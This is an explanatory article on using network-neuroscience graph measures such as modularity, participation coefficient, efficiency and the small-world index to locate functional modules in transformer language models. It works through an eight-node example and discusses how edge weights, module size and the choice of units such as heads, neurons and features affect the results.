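# Locating functional modules in large neural networks with graph measures of segregation and integration

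## What it means to locate a function in a network

A functional module is a group of parts in a network that together carry out one identifiable function. Neuroscientists look for such groups in the brain by describing it as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. They then measure how cleanly the points fall into dense clusters, which points bridge the clusters, and how few steps separate any two points. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same measures to large language models, the artificial neural networks that generate text, to try to find which parts of a model produce a given behaviour.

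One behaviour of language models is factual recall, such as continuing "The capital of Finland is" with "Helsinki". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the answer must come from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Even a small model has more than a hundred million weights. Locating factual recall means finding a much smaller set of parts that accounts for the answer, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what "accounts for" should mean.

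### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a standard test case, has twelve layers, and its vectors have 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so each token's vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. Given the text "The capital of Finland is", it gives "Helsinki" the highest probability if the layers have added the right information to that vector.

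Each layer starts with attention, which moves information between tokens and consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give the current token and every earlier one, then copies some information from those with high weights. One head might carry information about "Finland" forward to the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next. It works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that activation. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

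A unit, or single point of the graph, can be a head, a neuron, or an expert in some newer models, which replace the MLP with many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token. Many researchers prefer to use learned features, which are directions in activation space that a second network is trained to find, because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions (the problem of superposition). The residual stream usually serves as the channel between units rather than as a unit, because every head and neuron adds to it and everything in later layers takes its input from it.

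### Graphs and two kinds of connection

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. An edge may have a direction and a weight, which gives the strength of the connection. The adjacency matrix is a table of the whole graph, with one row and one column per node and the strength of each edge in the cells. A path is a chain of edges, and the distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, regardless of physical distance. Sporns (2010), in *Networks of the Brain*, stresses that defining the nodes and edges comes first and that every later statistic depends on it.

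Brain researchers have had to choose the nodes of their networks using rather coarse measurements. Simpson, Bowman and Laurienti (2013), in *Analyzing complex functional brain networks*, describe the usual procedure for functional MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygenation as a stand-in for neural activity. The scanner records a signal from each cube of tissue a few millimetres across. Researchers either use the cubes as about 20,000 separate nodes or average them into regions from an anatomical atlas and use the regions as nodes. They then compute how closely the activity of each pair of nodes rises and falls together, and often discard the weak associations.

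The result is a map of functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activities of two nodes. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which consists of fibre tracts in a brain and weights in an artificial network. The two can differ. Rubinov and Sporns (2010) point out in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* that functional connections often join regions with no anatomical link between them. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer of a transformer may both be active whenever the prompt concerns a Nordic capital. This gives them a strong functional connection, although neither can affect the other during a single pass through the model. Both respond to something that an earlier layer has added to the residual stream. Conversely, a large weight may join two units that are never active together on the prompts a researcher uses.

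A path in a structural graph is a possible route for information, while a path in a functional graph is a chain of correlations, which Rubinov and Sporns warn may not match any flow of information along the wiring. According to Sporns, the brain's structural connections stay fairly stable over seconds to minutes, while functional ones can rearrange within hundreds of milliseconds. The difference is more extreme in a language model in ordinary use, because its weights do not change at all and its functional connectivity depends entirely on the researcher's prompts.

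Neuroscientists also use the term "effective connectivity" for the causal influence of one node on another. They estimate it from the timing of signals or by disturbing one node and observing the others. It is much harder to measure in a brain than correlation.

### Segregation and integration

Rubinov and Sporns define functional segregation as the brain's ability to carry out specialised processing within densely interconnected groups of regions, and functional integration as its ability to rapidly combine specialised information from distributed regions. For the Finland prompt, segregation would mean that a densely connected group of units processes geographical facts and exchanges little information with the units that process grammar. Integration would be whatever combines the output of both groups so that the model names the right city in a grammatical sentence.

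Segregation and integration can rise together, although cutting links between groups often makes the groups more separate and the whole network less connected. Baum, Ciric and colleagues (2016) found such a joint rise in *Modular Segregation of Structural Brain Networks Supports the Development of Executive Function*. They used diffusion imaging, an MRI method for tracing fibre tracts, on 882 people aged 8 to 22, and built a structural graph of 234 regions for each person. With age, connections within modules grew stronger and connections between modules grew weaker, yet global efficiency, a standard measure of integration, also rose. Efficiency rose because the edges that strengthened with age included more of the edges that many shortest paths run through than expected by chance, and some of these lay between modules. A few such edges can keep a network integrated while most other connections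 between modules weaken.

Baum and colleagues also found that people with more segregated modules scored better on tests of executive function, as did people with higher global efficiency. The statistical evidence for these associations was far weaker than for the age trends (p-values of 0.018 and 0.037, against less than 10⁻¹⁰). They are also correlations across people based on whole-brain measures, so they do not show where in the brain executive function is located.

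*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) plots similar curves of modularity and global efficiency for graphs over the attention heads of five language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The paper treats the result as a hint that heads which transform information interact more widely in the middle of the computation. It presents the graphs as supplementary and rests its main case on other evidence, which seems the right weight to give them.

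### Where the measures came from

Neuroscientists adopted most of these measures from work on networks in general or on networks quite unlike the brain. The oldest idea is the small-world network, which Sporns credits to a 1998 paper by Watts and Strogatz. In such a network, a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, as in a regular grid, but any two nodes are only a few steps apart, as in a random graph. A few long-range connections are enough to produce both properties.

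*Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks* (Latora and Marchiori, 2001) replaced this pair of properties with one quantity, efficiency, which is high when distances are short. Global efficiency is measured across the whole network. Local efficiency is measured among a node's neighbours after that node is removed, so it shows how well they stay connected without it. On a scale where 1 means a direct link between every pair, the macaque cortex (69 areas) scored 0.52 globally and 0.70 locally. The Boston subway, with the distances between stations taken into account, scored 0.63 globally and 0.03 locally, so travel across the city is efficient, but closing one station badly disrupts travel between its neighbours.

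*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, by Newman and Girvan, defined modularity in 2004 as the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if edges were placed without regard to the groups. A year later, *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, by Guimerà and Amaral, added two measures of a single node's position. The within-module degree measures how well connected a node is inside its own group, and the participation coefficient measures how evenly its links spread over all the groups. The nodes in their networks were chemical compounds in the metabolism of twelve organisms, from bacteria to humans.

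In 2010, Rubinov and Sporns gathered these measures and many others into a free software toolbox and interpreted each in terms of the brain. Provincial hubs, which are highly connected nodes whose links stay inside their module, probably support segregation. Connector hubs, whose links reach many modules, probably support integration. Rubinov and Sporns call this classification heuristic, a qualification that is easy to forget when applying the labels to a new kind of network.

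### Three claims about location

Suppose a team announces that it has located the module for factual recall in a language model. It could be claiming any of the following:

- The model's graph divides into groups, and one of them looks like the recall group.
- A certain group of units is active when the model recalls facts.
- The model's recall of facts depends on that group.

A division of the graph is the easiest of these to obtain. Newman and Girvan warn that their algorithms always return some division, even for a completely random network, and they introduced modularity partly to distinguish good divisions from meaningless ones. But a high modularity value still describes only the pattern of edges. Their best-known example is a university karate club of 34 members, whose friendships the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded before a quarrel over fees split the club. Using only the friendships,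 one version of their method put all but one member on the correct side. The example is persuasive because Zachary knew which side each member had joined. Guimerà and Amaral also needed outside knowledge to find out what their modules did, so they compared them with an existing catalogue of metabolic pathways. In the bacterium *E. coli*, 17 of 19 modules drew more than a third of their compounds from a single pathway, and the other two did not match any pathway in a simple way.

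*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links GPT-2's attention heads into a graph, and a standard algorithm divides the 133 heads in its main connected part into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. All five induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, fall in one community. That is encouraging, but earlier researchers had already identified those heads by other means, and without their work the community would be a list of heads with no known function. Heads that do the same work also do not always share a module. The community with the induction heads includes two heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, but it always leaves out a third head of that type.

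To show that a group of units is active during recall, a researcher compares prompts that call for a stored fact with prompts that do not, and looks for units whose activations differ. A graph of functional connectivity cannot replace this comparison, even when it is computed from activations recorded while the model recalls capitals, because it records which units vary together and not whether they are more active for recall than for anything else. Even a clear difference in activation does not show that the units help retrieve the fact. Units that are active on "The capital of Finland is" may respond to country names, or to the likelihood that a place name comes next, and have no part in supplying "Helsinki".

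To show that a behaviour depends on a group, researchers have to intervene in the model. They usually do this by ablation, removing the group's contribution and checking whether the behaviour disappears. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) associates small sets of attention heads with eight functions, including recall, then tests for dependence by masking the heads and measuring how performance changes.

A function can depend on a component that doesn't perform it. In Alzheimer's disease, as Simpson and colleagues recount, the most reliable changes on one type of brain scan appear in a region called the precuneus, although the main symptom is memory loss and the hippocampus is the region chiefly responsible for memory. Network studies suggested that this is because the precuneus is a central hub, so damage there can spread to many other areas, including the hippocampus. A head that carries "Finland"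 to the end of the prompt could play a similar role. Without it, the model might fail to produce "Helsinki" even though neurons in other layers still store the fact.

Graph measures alone are evidence only about whether the network divides into groups. Modularity, participation coefficient and efficiency are all calculated from the adjacency matrix, which does not record the network's behaviour, so two networks with identical matrices get identical scores even if they compute different things. The measures can still help a researcher choose which groups to test first. Nobody can test every possible group among 36,864 neurons, but a researcher can start with a few dozen modules.

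The work therefore follows a fixed order. The researcher chooses the units, decides what counts as a connection between them, and divides the resulting graph into modules. The next step is to rank the units by their position within and between modules, and sometimes to measure the whole network as well. The researcher considers the behaviour only after these steps, first checking which modules are active when it occurs and then intervening on those modules.

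## The measures, with a worked example

A graph of eight nodes is small enough to work out every measure by hand. Nodes 1 to 4 all link to one another, nodes 5 to 8 all link to one another, and a single edge joins node 4 to node 5. Each group of four contains six edges, so the graph has 13 edges including the one between the groups. A node's degree is its number of edges, so nodes 4 and 5 have degree 4 and the other six nodes have degree 3. The obvious division puts nodes 1 to 4 in one module and nodes 5 to 8 in the other. The arithmetic is the same whether the nodes stand for attention heads or brain regions.

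### Modularity

Modularity, Q, compares the edges inside modules with what chance would put there if every node kept its degree. The version below is the formula of Guimerà and Amaral with one addition, the resolution parameter γ:

$$Q = \sum_{s=1}^{M}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here M is the number of modules, L the number of edges in the graph, l_s the number of edges inside module s, and d_s the sum of the degrees of that module's nodes. Researchers often set γ to 1. In the example, L is 13, and each module has 6 internal edges and a degree sum of 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13. The 13 edges have 26 ends, half of them in each module. An edge placed at random would therefore have both ends in the first module a quarter of the time and both in the second a quarter of the time, so we would expect half the edges to fall inside modules. In the graph, 12 of the 13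 do, so Q = 12/13 − 1/2 = 0.423.

Other divisions of the same graph have a lower Q. Putting all eight nodes in one module gives Q = 0, because every edge is inside the module and would also be if the edges were placed at random. Separating the odd-numbered nodes from the even-numbered ones leaves only 4 of the 13 edges inside modules and gives Q = −0.192.

The resolution parameter, γ, sets the weight of the chance term. Raising it favours more and smaller modules. In the example, a single module has a higher Q than two when γ is below about 0.15. Above about 2.17, Q is higher with nodes 4 and 5 as modules of their own. Values of Q computed with different γ are not comparable. *Aging and Network Properties* (Iordan, Cooke and colleagues, 2018) used γ = 1.25 to compare younger and older brains. At that setting, the two-module division above has a Q of 0.298 instead of 0.423.

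Finding the division with the highest Q takes a search algorithm, and judging whether that Q is surprising takes a null model.

### The participation coefficient

The participation coefficient, P, describes how evenly a node spreads its links over the modules:

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s=1}^{M}\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where k_i is the degree of node i and k_is is the number of its links to nodes in module s. Node 4 has three links in its own module and one in the other, so P = 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375. Node 1 has all three links in its own module, so P = 0.

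Cajic, Agius and colleagues (2023) interpret P as the probability that two random picks from a node's neighbours, made with replacement, lie in different modules (*On the information-theoretic formulation of network participation*).

One problem with this formula is that it ignores which module the node itself belongs to, so P measures how evenly a node's links are spread across modules, not how far they reach outside its own. A node whose links all lead to one foreign module gets P = 0, just like a node whose links all stay within its own module. An algorithm that maximises Q would usually move such a node to the module it links to. But many brain researchers take their modules from an existing map, as Baum and colleagues did in their main analysis, and the node then stays in the module the map assigns.

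P also has a maximum below 1, which is 1 − 1/M for a node whose links are spread evenly over all M modules. Guimerà and Amaral describe an even spread as giving a value close to one, which was accurate for their metabolic networks, where about 15 modules each gave a maximum of 0.93. In the eight-node graph the maximum is 0.5, and node 4 is at three quarters of it. Cajic and colleagues note that dividing P by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A node's degree can lower the maximum further. A node with two links can reach at most two modules, so its P cannot exceed 0.5 even in a graph with twenty modules.

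For a node with no edges, the formula divides zero by zero, so software has to adopt a convention. Setting each empty share to zero gives P = 1 − 0 = 1, which ranks the node highest, while setting P itself to zero ranks it lowest. This choice matters for sparse graphs. When Iordan and colleagues kept only the strongest 2% of connections, an average of 47 of their 234 brain regions became disconnected. If none of those regions had any edges, switching conventions would change the graph's average P by 0.20. It is safest to leave such nodes out and report how many there were.

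The Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p, also measures evenness. Cajic and colleagues prefer it to P and show that P is a first-order approximation to it. With two modules, both measures rank nodes identically, but with more, the rankings can differ. A node with six links split equally between two modules has a P of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. A node with five links in one module and one in each of two others has a lower P, 0.45, but a higher entropy, 0.80. A researcher who ranks nodes by P alone could check whether entropy puts the same nodes at the top.

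### Within-module degree and the roles of nodes

Within-module degree, z, compares a node with the other members of its module:

$$z_i = \frac{\kappa_i - \bar{\kappa}_{s}}{\sigma_{s}}$$

where κ_i is the number of links from node i to its own module s, and the other two symbols are the mean and standard deviation of that number over all nodes in the module. In the example every node has exactly three links inside its module. The standard deviation is zero, so z is undefined for the whole graph.

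Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 makes z computable. Nodes 1 and 2 then each have two links inside the module, and nodes 3 and 4 each have three. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so nodes 3 and 4 both get z = 1. They differ only in P, because node 4 has a link outside the module and node 3 does not.

Guimerà and Amaral used the two measures to sort nodes into seven roles. Nodes with z of at least 2.5 are hubs, and P subdivides both hubs and non-hubs. The last column of the table follows from the upper limit on P.

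| Role | z | P | Fewest modules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral node | below 2.5 | 0.05 or less | 1 |
| Peripheral node | below 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.62 | 2 |
| Non-hub connector | below 2.5 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 3 |
| Non-hub kinless node | below 2.5 | above 0.80 | 6 |
| Provincial hub | 2.5 or more | 0.30 or less | 1 |
| Connector hub | 2.5 or more | 0.30 to 0.75 | 2 |
| Kinless hub | 2.5 or more | above 0.75 | 5 |

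"Kinless" nodes spread their links so evenly across modules that they belong to none in particular. Many later studies keep only three categories: connector hubs, provincial hubs and peripheral nodes.

In the metabolic networks, a compound's role was related to how well it was conserved across species. Guimerà and Amaral checked how often a compound present in one species was missing from another. Connector hubs were the most conserved, as expected. Non-hub connectors were more conserved than provincial hubs despite having fewer links, a pattern that a ranking by degree alone would have missed. One example is N-carbamoyl-L-aspartate, which takes part in only three reactions but joins the pyrimidine pathway to the core of the metabolism. Guimerà and Amaral suggest that a module may contain alternative routes around a lost provincial hub, while losing a connector can cut modules off from each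 other.

The thresholds work poorly on small graphs. If software replaces the undefined z values in the eight-node graph with zero, node 4 counts as a peripheral node, although it is one end of the only bridge between the modules. With only two modules, its P cannot reach the 0.62 that a non-hub connector needs. The largest possible z in a module of n nodes is √(n − 1), using the population standard deviation, so a module with fewer than eight nodes cannot contain a hub by the 2.5 rule. A graph over the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 could easily have modules that small, and they would lack hubs because of their size, however their heads were connected.

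### Clustering and efficiency

The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. If e_i is the number of links among the neighbours of node i, then

$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i - 1)}$$

The neighbours of node 1 are nodes 2, 3 and 4, which all link to one another, so C = 1. The neighbours of node 4 are nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5. Only three of the six possible links among them exist, because node 5 links to none of the other three, so C = 0.5.

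Local efficiency also gives credit for indirect routes. It averages the inverse of the distance between each pair of neighbours:

$$E_{loc}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i(k_i - 1)}\sum_{j \neq h \in N_i}\frac{1}{d_{jh}}$$

where N_i is the set of neighbours of node i and d_jh is the number of steps between neighbours j and h. The sum includes each pair in both directions. A pair with no path between them contributes zero. For node 1 every distance is 1 and local efficiency is 1. For node 4, three pairs are one step apart and the three pairs that include node 5 have no path, so local efficiency is 3/6 = 0.5.

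Clustering and local efficiency are equal here because any two neighbours either link directly or cannot reach each other at all. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 makes the two measures differ. Node 3's neighbours, nodes 1, 2 and 4, then have two of three possible links, so C is 0.67. But nodes 1 and 2 can still reach each other in two steps through node 4, so local efficiency is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83.

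The distances in this formula must come from the subgraph of neighbours alone, as *The Architecture of Complex Systems* specifies. Local efficiency is meant to measure how well the neighbours stay connected without the node. If a program measures the distances in the full graph by mistake, any two neighbours are at most two steps apart, because there is always a path through the node. Local efficiency then never falls below 0.5, and node 4 would get 0.75.

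Global efficiency averages the inverse distance over all pairs of nodes in the graph:

$$E_{glob} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Eight nodes make 28 pairs. The 13 pairs joined by an edge are one step apart. Six pairs are two steps apart: node 5 with each of nodes 1 to 3, and node 4 with each of nodes 6 to 8. The remaining nine pairs, each made up of one of nodes 1 to 3 and one of nodes 6 to 8, are three steps apart. The inverse distances sum to 13 + 6/2 + 9/3 = 19, so global efficiency is 19/28 = 0.679.

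An older measure of integration is the average distance, which is 52/28 = 1.86 steps here. It becomes infinite when the graph is disconnected. Deleting the bridge makes 16 of the distances infinite, while global efficiency only drops to 12/28 = 0.429. Latora and Marchiori give this as a reason to prefer efficiency, and it matters in practice when researchers have removed all the weak edges from a graph. It is harder to say what a path of several steps means in a graph of correlations, and no formula can settle that.

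In the eight-node graph, nodes 4 and 5 have both the lowest local efficiency and the highest P. For node 4, both results come from its link to node 5, which belongs to another module and can reach node 4's other neighbours only through node 4. In other graphs, a neighbour can have one of these properties without the other. If node 1 also links to node 5 and the modules stay the same, node 4 still has three links inside its module and one outside, so its P remains 0.375. But node 5 can now reach nodes 1, 2 and 3 without node 4, so node 4's local efficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Conversely, a node at the centre of a star has a local efficiency of 0 and a P of 0 if its neighbours all belong to its own module and do not link to each other. Local efficiency is low when a node's neighbours depend on it to reach each other, whereas P is high when a node has links in several modules, so local efficiency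 cannot replace P for finding nodes that join modules.

### The small-world index

The small-world index, usually written σ, condenses the small-world pattern of high clustering and short distances into one number:

$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{rand}}{D / D_{rand}}$$

C is the average clustering coefficient, D is the average distance, and the other two terms come from random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. A graph counts as small-world if the result is well above 1. In the eight-node graph, C is 0.875 and D is 1.86.

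The random-graph values are the least reliable part of this calculation. For a random graph with N nodes and average degree k, Latora and Marchiori give a clustering of about k/N and an average distance of about ln N / ln(k − 1). With N = 8 and k = 3.25, these come to 0.41 and 2.56, which gives σ = 3.0. Simpson and colleagues instead give the random distance as log N / log k, which comes to 1.76 and gives σ = 2.0. Both distance formulas are meant for large graphs, and the first is clearly wrong here, since it implies that two tight groups with one bridge have shorter paths than a random graph. For a small graph, it is better to generate random graphs and measure them.

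Even then, σ combines two quantities, so a high value can come entirely from clustering. Reporting C and D separately, or local and global efficiency, loses no information and shows where the value comes from.

### Weights and signs

When edges have weights, most of the formulas, including those for Q and P, use sums of weights instead of counts of edges. *Communities for the Lagrangian Dynamics of the Turbulent Velocity Gradient Tensor* (2024), which applies these measures to turbulent flow, treats within-module degree the same way. If the bridge in the example has weight 3 and all other edges have weight 1, node 4 has equal weight in both modules and P reaches its maximum of 0.5. If the bridge has weight 9, most of node 4's weight is in the other module, and P falls back to 0.375, the same as at weight 1.

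Clustering needs a new formula, because a triangle has three weights. Viswanathan, Spinney and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Brain Connectivity Development Using Sign‐Aware Graph Theory Metrics*, use the geometric mean of the three:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{k_i(k_i-1)}\sum_{j,h}\left(w_{ij}\,w_{jh}\,w_{hi}\right)^{1/3}$$

The k_i in this formula still counts edges, so a weak edge adds as much to it as a strong one. If the bridge has a weight of only 0.01, the P of node 4 drops to 0.007, as it should. But its clustering coefficient stays at 0.5, because the bridge belongs to no triangle and still counts as a full edge in the denominator. Very weak edges can therefore make a node look like a gap between groups when it is barely connected to the second group.

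Efficiency depends on path lengths, so a strong connection has to count as a short distance. Researchers often set the length of an edge to one divided by its weight and add up the lengths along a path. Latora and Marchiori then divide the graph's efficiency by that of an ideal graph in which every pair of nodes has a direct link, and *Economic Small-World Behavior in Weighted Networks* does the same for each neighbourhood to get local efficiency. The effect of weighting can be large, as in the Boston subway, where global efficiency drops from 0.63 to 0.10 if every tunnel counts as one step. The ideal graph is harder to define for a neural network, because two attention heads that share no edge have no obvious equivalent of the known distance between two subway stations that no tunnel joins.

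The formulas don't work with negative weights, which can arise when the weights are correlations. If the bridge has weight −1, node 4 has a total weight of 3 − 1 = 2 and a P of 1 − (3/2)² − (−1/2)² = −1.5, which is not a meaningful value. Researchers usually take absolute values or drop the negative edges. Taking absolute values treats negatively correlated units as if they were positively correlated, and dropping the edges discards the negative correlations.

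Using the absolute values of all connections instead of keeping only the positive ones can reverse a finding. Viswanathan and colleagues scanned adolescents up to three times between the ages of 12 and 18 and built graphs of 333 brain regions. They tested how the effect of age on each measure varied along an axis from sensory and motor regions to association regions, which handle more abstract processing. With absolute values, age effects on clustering and local efficiency were stronger toward the association end (correlations of 0.32 and 0.43 with a region's position on the axis). With positive connections only, they were stronger toward the sensory and motor end (−0.23 and −0.28). P showed no significant pattern with either method. Only about 16% of the connections were negative, too few to build a reliable graph from those alone.

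### Module size and the choice of modules

P depends on the size of the modules even when a node's outside links stay the same. Suppose the first module of the example grows to ten nodes, all linked to one another. Node 4 now has nine links inside the module and still has its one link to node 5. Its P falls from 0.375 to 0.18, even though the node is as much of a bridge as before.

Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, propose a correction. They rewire the network at random many times, keeping every node's degree and the original module labels, and record how many links each node has to each module. The normalised participation coefficient measures how far the real links depart from the random ones:

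$$P^{norm}_i = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\left(\frac{k_{is} - k_{is}^{rand}}{k_i}\right)^2}$$

where the value marked "rand" is the median over the rewired networks. The factor of one half keeps the result between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the node's links fall across the modules just as chance would place them. In a large module the random networks also give a node many inside links, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of size.

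In the eight-node graph, node 4 has three links to one module and one to the other. Its median after rewiring is two to each, so its normalised P is 0.75. Node 1 has three links inside its module and none outside. Its medians after rewiring are one and two, so its normalised P is 0.33. Node 4 still scores higher than node 1, but node 1 no longer scores zero, although it has no outside links. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this side effect. Readers therefore cannot interpret normalised values on the ordinary scale or apply the role thresholds in the table above to them.

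Their clearest evidence comes from a network of the 500 busiest airports. Eight of the top ten airports by ordinary P were in Central and South America, which formed the smallest module. The top airports by normalised P included New York's JFK, Toronto and Frankfurt, which have many intercontinental flights. Punta Cana in the Dominican Republic also ranked near the top with only 52 connections, against 218 for JFK, so a high normalised P does not require many connections.

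In brain scans of 1,003 adults, module size explained far more of the variance in ordinary P than in normalised P, a difference of 0.64. The difference fell to 0.01 when Pedersen and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 2, which produced many small modules. In these brain networks, normalising P therefore mattered mainly when modules were few and large.

The claim that normalised P relates more strongly to working memory is weaker. The correlations were 0.14 and 0.11, and the confidence interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.08, included zero. The correction is justified because it removes a known distortion, not because it predicts behaviour better.

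It is also slow. Pedersen and colleagues used 1,000 rewirings and warn about computing time above 1,000 nodes. A graph of attention heads is small enough, but a graph of all 36,864 neurons in the smallest GPT-2 would take a lot of computing time. They mention faster alternatives that need more study, such as counting only the links that leave the module or subtracting the part of P that module size predicts. *Chimera-like states in modular neural networks* (2015) instead divides a node's links to each module by the number of nodes in that module before comparing them.

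Correcting P for size does not remove its dependence on where the module boundaries lie. At γ = 2.2, the example has higher modularity when nodes 4 and 5 each form their own module than under the original two-module partition. Node 4 then has three links to one module and one to another, so its P is still 0.375. But node 1 now has two links to its own module and one to node 4's, which gives it a P of 0.444. The six ordinary nodes therefore outrank the two bridges, even though the edges are the same.

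*Mining the modular structure of protein interaction networks* (2014) found a milder version of this in real data. An algorithm that produced larger modules gave proteins lower values of P overall, because links between small modules became internal links when the modules merged. The paper argues that this is partly why earlier studies had reported few high-participation proteins. Conclusions about a whole network can be more robust than the ranking of single nodes, though. Baum and colleagues found the same decline in average P with age whether they took the modules from an existing map or computed them from their own data. Anyone who reports a list of high-P units should at least repeat the calculation with several values of γ and see which units stay on the list.

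### A different quantity with a similar name

The participation ratio, which also appears in research on the internals of neural networks, is not the participation coefficient. It estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal directions, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

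The participation ratio is 10 for activations that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, and 1 for activations that vary along a single line. It uses no graph or modules, and it describes a whole set of activations instead of one node. It is easy to confuse with the participation coefficient, partly because both formulas contain a sum of squared shares. Their values help to tell them apart, since a participation ratio is never below 1 and the participation coefficient of a node with at least one edge is always below 1.

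## Choosing the units

The nodes of the graph can be attention heads, neurons, experts, learned features (also called sparse features), clusters of features, or pieces of the weight matrices. The model's architecture fixes the boundaries of heads, neurons and experts, but not of the others. The number of nodes also varies enormously with the choice of unit.

### How many nodes there are

Google's nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each (*Gemma 2*, 2024), or 672 heads in total. If each head is a node, the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs number 225,456, few enough for an ordinary laptop to handle.

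The model has 14,336 neurons per layer, half the feedforward dimension of 28,672 given in the report, which counts two projections. Gemma's MLP computes two vectors of equal length, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies them entry by entry. Each entry of the product is one neuron. The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *gemma-2-9b-it / config.json*, sets the width at 14,336. With that width, the weights add up to exactly the 8,324,201,984 non-embedding parameters in the report. The report also doubles the width of the 27-billion-parameter version. It gives 73,728, while *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) prints the model's structure with two projections of 36,864.

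| Units of Gemma-2-9B | Nodes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 672 | 225,456 |
| Neurons in one layer | 14,336 | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Neurons in all layers | 602,112 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Sparse features, at 16,384 per layer | 688,128 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |

The figure per layer in the last row comes from a connectome study of the newer Gemma 3. At four bytes per value, the connections between all pairs of neurons would fill about 725 gigabytes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neurons as its units. The largest of its six models has 88 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 3.2 × 10¹² pairs.

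Researchers therefore often use attention heads as the units, sample the neurons, or build a separate graph for each layer. A graph of heads leaves out the MLPs, which may store the fact that a prompt asks for. Separate graphs for the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B contain only 2.4% of all neuron pairs, and no module in them can span two layers. Sampling can miss a function that depends on few neurons. If 200 neurons produced a behaviour, a random sample of 5,000 from the whole model would include fewer than two of them on average.

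Papers also differ in what they count as a neuron. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 737,280 MLP neurons in Gemma-3-12B, plus 393,216 entries of the vectors inside attention heads. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 3,584 neurons per layer for Gemma-2-9B, which is the width of the residual stream. For some of these units, correlations depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

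### Units that depend on the choice of axes

Suppose that activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, x with variance 1 and y with variance 4. A researcher who treats x and y as units finds a correlation of zero and draws no edge. Another researcher describes the same activations with axes rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The covariance of u and v is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and each has a variance of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Their correlation is therefore −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, which most studies would count as a strong connection. Rotating the axes the other way gives +0.6, so the edge and its sign both come from the choice of axes.

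In the residual stream, nothing about the model's behaviour favours one set of axes over another. If a layer reads the stream h through a weight matrix W, we can rotate the stream by a matrix R and replace W with WRᵀ. The layer then computes

$$(WR^{T})(Rh) = Wh$$

and receives the same input as before. Matrices that write to the stream get the opposite treatment, with W becoming RW. The normalisation in Gemma 2 divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which we can fold into the next matrix, or turn into a matrix of its own where Gemma normalises a layer's output. The rotated model gives the same answer to every prompt, but a correlation graph over its 3,584 coordinates can look entirely different.

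Neurons are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For two neurons with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, inputs of 1 and −1 give activations of 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs with the formula above, they become 1.41 and 0, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The surrounding weights cannot compensate for the rotation, so the model's computation depends on the neurons' axes. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

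Attention heads also have real boundaries, since each head computes its own attention weights. But the axes of a head's value vector, which holds the information the head copies between tokens, can rotate freely because the vector passes only through linear steps before the head writes its output. Value entries therefore make poor nodes in a correlation graph, even when a paper calls them neurons.

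### Heads and experts

Attention heads are convenient units because there are few of them, their boundaries are clear, and earlier research has identified what some of them do. But a head may perform only part of a computation, and it may have more than one role.

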